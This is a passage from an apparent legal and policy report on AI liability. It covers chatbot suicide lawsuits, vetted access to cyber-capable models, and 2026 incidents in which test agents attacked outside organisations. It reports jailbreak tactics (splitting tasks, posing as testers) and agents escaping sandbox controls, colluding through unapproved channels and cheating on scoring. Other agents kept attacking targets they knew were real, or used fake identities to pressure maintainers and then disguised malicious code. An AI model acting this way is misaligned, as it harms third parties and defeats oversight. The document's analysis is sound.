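OpenAI will have difficulty showing that Raine's use was unforeseeable, because it had already taken steps against such use. Its guidelines had listed self-harm as dangerous content since 2022, its terms forbade people to use ChatGPT for suicide, and its software scanned their messages for signs of it. ChatGPT's hundred referrals also weaken the claim that his use was unforeseeable, since they are good evidence both that it offered help and that it repeatedly detected the danger.

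OpenAI could make the narrower claim that it expected suicidal users but not one who would keep hiding his purpose. This isn't very convincing either, because developers hire testers to trick their models before release, expecting users to try the same. The family also says that ChatGPT often gave no warning, even in the first exchange on a subject. If so, Raine had nothing to get around.

A ban in the terms of use should not be decisive either. If it were, any manufacturer could make a common misuse "unforeseeable" by forbidding it in the small print. The chair maker, for example, could do this with a label saying "do not stand".

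Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on what a reasonable maker would have expected, so a company that had never thought about suicidal teenagers would not win on this point. This answers a reasonable worry on OpenAI's side, that careful companies may seem worse off than those that never considered the harm if courts treat every safeguard as an admission that the company foresaw it. OpenAI can still use its safeguards to help show that it took care, but not to show that the harm took it by surprise.

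The misuse defence is stronger when a user plans a crime. A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A person planning a shooting may ask questions that each look ordinary, like the phishing emails that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, though this gunman's questions may not have. In Raine's case, OpenAI's own software had flagged the messages.

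### Causation and shared fault

Even if the use was foreseeable, the family has to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the death, though not necessarily the only one. American courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the chain of causation, but they made exceptions, for instance where the defendant's wrongdoing had caused the person's mental state. OpenAI's evidence about Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts is clearly relevant, but it isn't a complete answer, because suicide safeguards are meant to protect people who are already at risk.

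The family's lawyers say the share of Raine's chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 17% in April. They attribute the rise to the instructions OpenAI changed in February. The same figures would appear if Raine had become more ill for other reasons and turned to ChatGPT more often as a result. A jury will probably learn more from the content of the conversations than from the trend.

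California juries can also divide fault, even in strict-liability cases, as the Florida jury did between Tesla and its driver. Jurors judge a child's conduct against that of a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience, so they would probably hesitate to assign much of the blame to a 16-year-old in crisis. Another of the coordinated suits, *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, concerns a woman whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI can still blame the son in that case, but it can't blame the woman because she took no part in the conversations.

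Dividing the fault suits these facts much better than the complete misuse defence. It lets a jury consider Raine's history and his alleged evasions without pretending that OpenAI could not have foreseen them.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

An earlier case gives some idea of how courts may treat these arguments. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that product liability law does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas" (quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). It also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims.

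In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case against Character Technologies and Google continue. She treated the app as a product only where Garcia complained about its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not about the ideas in its conversations. She also declined to decide, at that early stage, whether the chatbot's output was speech. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* therefore overstates the result in its title. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. It doesn't bind the judge in California.

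Conway's distinction would help the Raines with several complaints, such as those about GPT-4o's memory and its failure to end conversations. It is less clear how it applies to the sentences ChatGPT wrote to their son, which are probably the most damaging evidence. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted by Daily Journal, said that if AI output counts as protected speech, these conversations might be protected too, as a book about suicide is. But a book does not answer one troubled reader for hours a day, and OpenAI's training influences how ChatGPT answers, so those answers are partly a matter of design.

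Juries have recently accepted design claims against other online services. In March 2026, state juries in New Mexico and California returned verdicts against social media companies over harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

### "The AI did it"

A company can also blame the AI system. No one at OpenAI wrote the sentences Raine read, and a defendant might argue that an unpredictable system produced them by itself. In California, Assembly Bill 316 has barred this defence since 1 January 2026 for anyone who developed, modified or used the system.

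AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system for harm, but the plaintiff must still prove a defect or carelessness. The law also expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. It therefore doesn't affect OpenAI's defence, which blames Raine rather than ChatGPT.

Companies may still use part of the forbidden defence in other words. The company whose budgeting chatbot forged payslips could not tell a court that the chatbot acted alone, but it could say that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and could not have foreseen the forgery. This is a better argument than "the AI did it" because the company has to show what it did to find out how the chatbot might behave.

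### California's SB 243

California also wrote a rule that applies before anyone is hurt. SB 243, by the state senator Steve Padilla, has governed companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which may well include ChatGPT, though OpenAI could dispute that. Operators must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
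- have a published protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users in crisis to a helpline
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- report each year, from July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Lacking a protocol is a violation no matter what users do, so the duty to have one avoids much of the argument in *Raine*.

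SB 243 might not have saved Raine, however. OpenAI says ChatGPT had already referred him to help more than a hundred times. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the suit asks for more than SB 243 requires, including mandatory age verification and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods. Some child-safety groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators weakened it. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. Technology trade groups had opposed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm. Newsom feared that this would effectively ban minors from using companion chatbots at all.

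### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has settled several of the questions still open in California. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, including cloud-based AI, so a company in OpenAI's position could not avoid the directive by calling its chatbot a service. However, information does not count as a product, and companies will probably argue that a chatbot's answers are information.

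A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges have to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the behaviour of children. Terms of use can't exclude liability. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the harm.

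The biggest change may be in how people prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If a product is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving that it was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the victim need only show that this is likely. The company can then try to disprove it. American plaintiffs have strong powers to demand documents but get no such presumption.

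The Directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss. The bank that lent $30,000 against forged payslips could not use it, because only individuals can claim and purely financial losses do not count. Someone unfairly rejected by hiring software could not use it either. A separate proposal would have made it easier to sue over other harm from AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

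### Liability and regulation

Some people would rely on lawsuits instead of new safety rules. If a company knows it will have to pay for any harm its chatbot causes, legislators don't have to guess how the chatbot might go wrong. The company can choose the cheapest effective precaution, and it usually knows its product better than an official would. Lawsuits also bring out documents that no regulator has asked for. The law professor Gabriel Weil, a critic of the Illinois shield, has proposed extending this approach to disasters. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes letting courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that show a company risked a disaster too large to compensate.

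In September 2026 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, replied that liability and regulation are not alternatives. The legal economist Steven Shavell had reached a similar conclusion in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), where he argued that many activities need both. In his analysis, the case for liability is stronger when companies know more about the risk than regulators do and when liability costs less to run, while the case for regulation is stronger when wrongdoers couldn't pay for the harm or victims wouldn't sue.

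By these measures, liability suits a case like Raine's fairly well, since OpenAI knows the product and can pay damages, and the plaintiffs have the transcripts. It is poorly suited to the catastrophes that SB 1047 and SB 53 address. Liability and regulation can also support each other. A company that breaks SB 243 gives its users grounds to sue, and an EU court will presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury.

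Some members of Congress want to make it easier to sue AI developers, while the White House wants to limit what states can do. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law, ending the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could then sue a developer for a defective design or a missing warning. A House Democrat's draft bill of October 2026 has a similar aim.

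### What lawsuits miss

A plaintiff has to know what happened before suing. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, spent three months without information while the police examined his devices, The San Francisco Focal reported. They then found American lawyers. Other families may never see the conversations.

Even families who sue may be unable to prove their case. Suppose that 100 users of a chatbot would have died by suicide in a given year anyway, and that a design flaw raises the number to 120. The flaw has caused 20 deaths, but without further evidence, each of the 120 families can show only a one-in-six chance that it caused their loss. A civil court normally requires a chance better than one in two, so all of them could lose. Courts could also make the opposite error. If the chatbot had also talked 50 people out of suicide, none of them would appear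 in court, and a jury would see only the deaths. A regulator with data on all users could count both the deaths and the suicides prevented.

State governments can fill part of this gap, because they can sue without finding an injured family. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. This charge also weakens the misuse defence, because the way people use a product doesn't make a false advertisement true. But the states can challenge only what OpenAI claimed or did, and they too are acting after the harm.

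Lawsuits can prevent some harm before any verdict. TechSpot credits the Raines' suit with several changes at OpenAI, including a rule that ChatGPT may not discuss suicide with users under 18. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes further safeguards for danger that emerges gradually. Such changes still follow a death, however, and the company decides how far they go. If a model helped someone kill thousands of people, its developer might owe more in damages than it could pay. Survivors would then be only partly compensated, and other developers would learn which precaution was missing only after the deaths.

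## Cyberattacks with AI: identity checks and vetted access for users

Lawsuits like the Raines' do little to deter a foreign intelligence service, which is unlikely to appear in court or pay damages. Some developers therefore try to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers by checking who their customers are.

Identity checks and vetted access are most developed in computer security, where attackers and defenders often want the same help. To find out whether a hospital's records are safe, a tester has to try to break into them. As in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of phishing emails, the wording of a request often doesn't show who is asking, so the developer has to find out some other way.

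### The 2025 espionage campaign and later attacks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by some users of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity "with high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

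People chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret.

To get around Claude's safeguards, the attackers split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. They also told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on a defensive test. Identity checks are meant to test such claims against evidence from outside the conversation.

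Anthropic blamed the attackers, who in its words "manipulated" Claude Code. In Stone's terms, this is an intentional cause. A critic could also call the attack foreseeable misuse, since posing as a tester is an obvious trick. Anthropic partly accepted this by improving its own detection and urging other developers to invest in safeguards. It banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but it could not punish anyone.

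A year later, such attacks were much more common. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world, but it named no culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

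### How Anthropic grades access

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Only customers Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos, so what a customer can do with the model depends on what Anthropic knows about them.

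Consider a hypothetical hospital whose security staff want to know whether a newly reported flaw would let an intruder reach patient records. Claude will help them review code and fix known faults without any special approval, but it may refuse to confirm that someone could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what the hospital has to do next:

1. An administrator applies on behalf of the whole hospital, giving its legal name, address and registration number.
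2. The administrator proves their own identity with a physical government photo ID and, if asked, a live selfie.
3. The hospital describes its security work and confirms that it has certain protections, such as a second login step besides a password.
4. Anthropic approves a level of access, and the administrator decides which staff receive it.
5. Anthropic monitors how they use the model. By default it keeps Mythos data for 30 days for this purpose.

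There are three levels of access:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
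| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The hospital would probably need only Defense Access. For Red Team Access, it would also have to run background checks and prove its expertise, for example with staff certifications and a redacted test report. A security firm needs separate approval before using its access to serve clients. No level allows extortion, mass destruction of data or election interference. According to an Anthropic email posted by Fintable (2026), the company also blocks ransomware development for everyone.

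### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, now also called Daybreak. Individuals must verify their identity with a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also log in with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to use the account. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply.

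Daybreak has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI says Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but need Red to get fewer from the stronger Astra. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval and accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. In an earlier announcement, OpenAI promised "safeguards that rise with capability".

OpenAI's contract with organisations also assigns some of the blame in advance. Under the published terms, the customer is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved credentials, and it may not share or resell access without permission. If a use that breaks the terms harms a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limit on the customer's liability. This contract concerns the customer's violations, unlike the contracts that SB 1047 would have voided, which concerned the developer's. The customer's violations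 could still include an intrusion that no one at the organisation intended.

### Who decides, and who hears appeals

For most vetted access to AI, the developer writes the rules, applies them and hears the complaints. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, and an approved user can report a request that Anthropic's filters blocked by mistake. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* offers banned users an appeal form, which goes to the company's own safeguards team. By contrast, a person who is refused a driving licence by a public authority can usually challenge the decision in court.

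OpenAI explains less, and its support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or say what checks led to it. After a fault in its process, OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue members. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

Some reasons for refusal have little to do with the applicant's conduct. In the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic wrote that it considered the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions against spying, but an honest tester can do little to satisfy them if their country's laws count against them. By December, Anthropic had removed this list from the page.

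### The export order of June 2026

The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, and in June 2026 it also briefly decided which ordinary users could have access. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two earlier models, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The restriction on certain users thus became a ban on the product. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

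The order did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, this method exposed only minor flaws that were already known. If Anthropic understood the concern correctly, the government responded to a suspected weakness in the system by restricting its users.

About 100 American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. These conditions again put duties on the developer. OpenAI had meanwhile limited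 GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Some European lawmakers instead called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI.

### Identity checks in American and Chinese law

Anthropic and OpenAI set their levels of access as company policy. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to check their users' identities. The main American proposal for such checks would apply to cloud computing firms, which rent out servers.

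In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms identify their foreign customers and record their details, including names, addresses and means of payment. The firms would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department wanted to stop foreign hackers from hiding their identities by renting American servers. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud firms, had suggested "know your customer" duties for powerful AI in 2023, so not every company that would bear the cost opposed the idea.

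Like the identity check in SB 1047, the proposal would help find someone training a dangerous model. It would be less useful against a group like the one Anthropic caught, which used a finished model through ordinary-looking accounts.

China requires identity checks much more widely. Its Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires companies to confirm users' real identities before giving them internet access, phone service, messaging or a place to publish. Rules in force since January 2023 extend this requirement to services that generate media with AI. These services can verify a user through a mobile number or identity card. Companies must carry out the checks, but the purpose is to make users answerable for what they do.

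China's system requires less information about each person than Anthropic's but covers far more people. It identifies users but doesn't show whether they have the training and permission to test a bank's computers. It also removes anonymity from government critics as well as fraudsters. Vetting users only for access to a few dangerous abilities is easier to justify, because anyone who declines the check can still use the ordinary model.

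### Tracing an agent to its owner

Knowing a customer's name helps little after an attack unless someone can connect the attack to that customer. The victim sees the harmful messages or network traffic. The company hosting the model has records of conversations and the accounts behind them, but doesn't know which of the millions caused the harm. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to match what the victim sees to the conversation that caused it.

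Suppose an AI agent sends a shop's returns desk thousands of abusive messages. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts an unusual reference code in a reply. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code enters the model company's records. The body then asks the company to search its records from a short period for the code. Once the company finds the account, it can warn or suspend the owner, and give the police the owner's name if the law requires it.

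A criminal could filter out strange codes before they reach the model. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues hide the signal in the meaning of the text, for example in an unusual combination of topic and tone. The agent needs that information to do its job, so removing it makes the agent less effective. In their experiments, simple codes identified the right session almost every time when the owner was not trying to hide, and the signals based on meaning still worked when the owner tried to evade detection.

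The method works whether the owner is a fraudster or a careless business that gave its agent a badly worded goal. An investigator can find the account first and decide about blame afterwards. Not every agent has to display its owner's identity all the time.

But the method requires the company to keep searchable records of its customers' conversations, and it has agreed with some organisations to keep none. Without strict limits, officials could also use the method to identify people who have done nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues propose that companies accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and log them for auditors.

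### Why vetting depends on tests of the model

A developer needs to know what its model can do before deciding which abilities to restrict. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says it keeps Fable and Mythos separate because of its models' growing skill in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI gave the American and British governments' AI evaluation institutes access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its abilities and safeguards.

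The safeguards on the public version need testing too, because vetting achieves little if anyone can get the same help from Fable with a clever prompt. Anthropic says that outside and internal testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a trick that unlocked a wide range of its cyber abilities. It expects someone to find one eventually.

If legislators made user vetting compulsory for dangerous models, they would also need to require tests for dangerous abilities, as the EU does for cyber risks from the most advanced models. Otherwise developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities, the problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. Perault's choice between regulating use and regulating development is less clear-cut here, because a rule about users would depend on a duty to test the model.

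### The costs for honest users

Vetting requires honest people to give up some privacy. They hand over a passport and perhaps a selfie, and the company stores their conversations about security flaws. Anthropic says that an outside firm, Persona, holds the images, and that it does not train models on them or share them for marketing. It may still have to disclose them in legal proceedings, which could reasonably worry a researcher who studies government spyware.

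Independent researchers find it harder than large firms to get full access. At Anthropic they can't go beyond Defense Access, and OpenAI's programme is closed to people under 18 and unavailable in some regions. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Anthropic's filters blocked in the morning and the company approved three hours later. Its author thought the block was right, but suspected that approval favoured people with published work and ties to a known organisation. One case is weak evidence, but Anthropic's list of acceptable proof for Red Team Access also supports that suspicion, since talented newcomers may have nothing on the list.

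The companies can also influence which security firms succeed, since a firm with the strongest model may find flaws that its rivals miss. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) quoted no outside authority to support its title, but it reported that Anthropic's Dianne Penn admitted Fable 5's cautious settings might turn away some legitimate security work.

Anthropic has tried to reduce the exclusion. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers could use Mythos 5 through Anthropic's security product, and soon through partners' tools, without direct access to the model. The company also set up a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. Defenders of vetting can fairly argue that researchers may be worse off without it, because a company that could not tell its customers apart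 might refuse risky requests from all of them.

### What vetting cannot reach

Martin reports that the NCSC blamed the spread of AI-assisted attacks largely on free hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Both sources let attackers avoid the checks. Someone who runs an open-weight model has no account that a company could close, and Chocron and colleagues' method doesn't cover such models. A reseller lets strangers use a model through other people's accounts, so tracing an attack leads to the reseller first. The model company can close those accounts, and physical keys and short-lived credentials make access harder to resell.

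A hostile state can also issue genuine passports in false names or set up a security firm as a front. Anthropic's requirements for smaller testing firms include a year-old business registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. These requirements make a front firm slower and more expensive to set up, but they would not stop a patient intelligence service.

Vetting customers also can't predict how their AI agents will behave. In 2026, agents under test attacked outside organisations, although the testers were known and had not asked for the attacks. In such a case, investigators can use the identity check to find out whom to contact, but the check does not prevent the attack.

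OpenAI acknowledges that its checks won't prevent all misuse and describes them as one safeguard among several. Another safeguard is the security of the computers under attack. Since the attackers were using familiar weaknesses, the NCSC stressed the usual precautions, which work whether an intruder uses an open-weight model or a stolen account. Some of the responsibility therefore falls on the organisations that run those computers, which are often the only ones who can fix a flaw before an attacker finds it.

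## The 2026 testing incidents: harm without a user who intended it

Identity checks and vetted access are meant to keep a model away from people who would use it to attack others. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that AI agents had attacked or interfered with outside organisations without being asked to. The developers' staff or professional testers were running the agents.

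Most of the incidents happened during hacking tests. In a typical test, an agent has to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Testers usually switch off some of the safeguards that customers get, because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of the models had solved before. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents stuck on these tasks got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The agents shared discoveries through an unapproved channel and searched other companies' systems for answers. Most of the agents ran on a research model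 that OpenAI had never planned to release.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the intruder could have changed the company's private source code, but that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials. Its investigators used a Chinese open-weight model because the safeguards on commercial AI models could not distinguish them from attackers, a problem that vetted access is supposed to solve.

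The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most of them had already found the correct flag by cheating, but they had read a description of the test online and believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this.

OpenAI gave outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research access to information about the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unapproved channel within a week. Some refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. Another paused, noting that it should not harm real infrastructure, but continued after a second agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI concluded that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The outside researchers had only six days for their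 work. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that no rule required OpenAI to publish so much detail.

### Anthropic's tests and the government websites

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. A contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the access was on because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

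- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised that the system was real and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
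- An unreleased model broke into a third organisation's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed.

Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in the set-up of the tests than in Claude. By September it had identified two recurring faults in the models: "biased reasoning", a tendency to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and "recklessness" in pursuing a task. Anthropic is responsible under either explanation, but the remedy under the July explanation is a better-sealed test environment, while under the September one it is different training.

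On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed several milder cases, some of which came from its staff's ordinary use of Claude rather than from tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", told every agency involved and briefed the White House.

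### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI had meanwhile been testing seven models on simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access, as it usually did, to learn what an attacker with normal tools could achieve. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It then used fake identities it had created to pressure one of the maintainers who review changes to the project to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within about an hour.

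The set-up partly explains the agent's behavior. Some instructions contained errors that made the task look impossible by permitted means, and none told the agent to leave real people alone. But the agent also behaved this way in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

AISI and Anthropic then examined the model itself, and both published their findings on 23 October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that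 Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

### Whether anyone committed a crime

If a person had done what these agents did, prosecutors would have had a strong case. But computer-crime law generally depends on what a person intended or knew. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that the accused meant to access a program or data and knew that the access was unauthorised. Both laws also cover reckless damage, but the American one still requires intentional access, and the British one knowledge that the act was unauthorised.

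In three hypothetical cases, a tester's criminal liability depends on whether the tester intended the access. The first tester tells an agent to break into Hugging Face. She is guilty, just as she would be if she had written the attack software herself. The second tells an agent to attack a simulated network, and it goes on to attack Hugging Face while he is asleep. He intended access only to a system his employer had built for the test, so he has probably committed no crime, however badly he set up the test. The third learns on Tuesday that her agent is inside a real company's servers and lets it run until Friday because the results are interesting. A prosecutor could argue that the access was intentional from Tuesday onwards.

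The people in the real incidents mostly resemble the second tester. OpenAI's staff come closest to the third, because they had seen warnings for weeks. In late May one of its teams noticed agents using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, and the employee on call advised that there was no need to stop it. However, that alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own network, and knowing that an agent is misbehaving there is different from knowing that it will break into another organization's network.

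Some of what the agents wrote looks much more like guilty knowledge. One agent wrote that using the credentials it had found was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. The same line in a human hacker's diary would be strong evidence of guilt. But no court can convict an AI agent, and its reasoning does not prove what anyone at OpenAI knew. A few American courts have combined what several employees knew to establish what their company knew, but an AI agent is not an employee. Similarly, Anthropic described Claude as reckless, but Anthropic itself would be reckless in the legal sense only if someone there was aware of the risk and took it anyway.

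In the case of the malicious package, even the agent was not targeting a particular victim. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, notes that the model did not reach the 15 systems and had no information about them. The systems downloaded the package themselves during normal operation.

A prosecution would also probably fall on an individual. Like Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber operator, the employee who advised on 27 June that the test could continue was the last person who could have stopped the machine, and was working within a system that others had designed. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits this employee better than Vasquez, who was streaming a television show at the time.

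### Negligence

Negligence law doesn't require a guilty mind, only a careless breach of duty that causes a loss the law will compensate. The three testers are in quite different positions:

| Tester | How the agents got online | Warning before the harm | Loss to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They got past its controls | Staff saw forbidden internet use in May and a security alert in June | Hugging Face's repairs and stolen data |
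| Anthropic | By mistake | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of the mistake until July | Stolen data and credentials, and the cost of repairs |
| AISI | On purpose | OpenAI had disclosed its own incident days earlier | Little, because the attack failed |

The case against OpenAI is the most serious. On 5 July its security staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. The staff repaired the service, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders who handled the July response did not realise that the agents had been cooperating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning during much of their training, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than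 a day before the breach. That version benefits from hindsight, so the one available in July might have done worse.

OpenAI could answer that it had tested its controls and that the agents used previously unknown flaws in both its own systems and Hugging Face's. This is a fair point about the exact route the agents took, but it is less persuasive about the general danger, since OpenAI was running the tests to find out how good its models were at breaking into systems.

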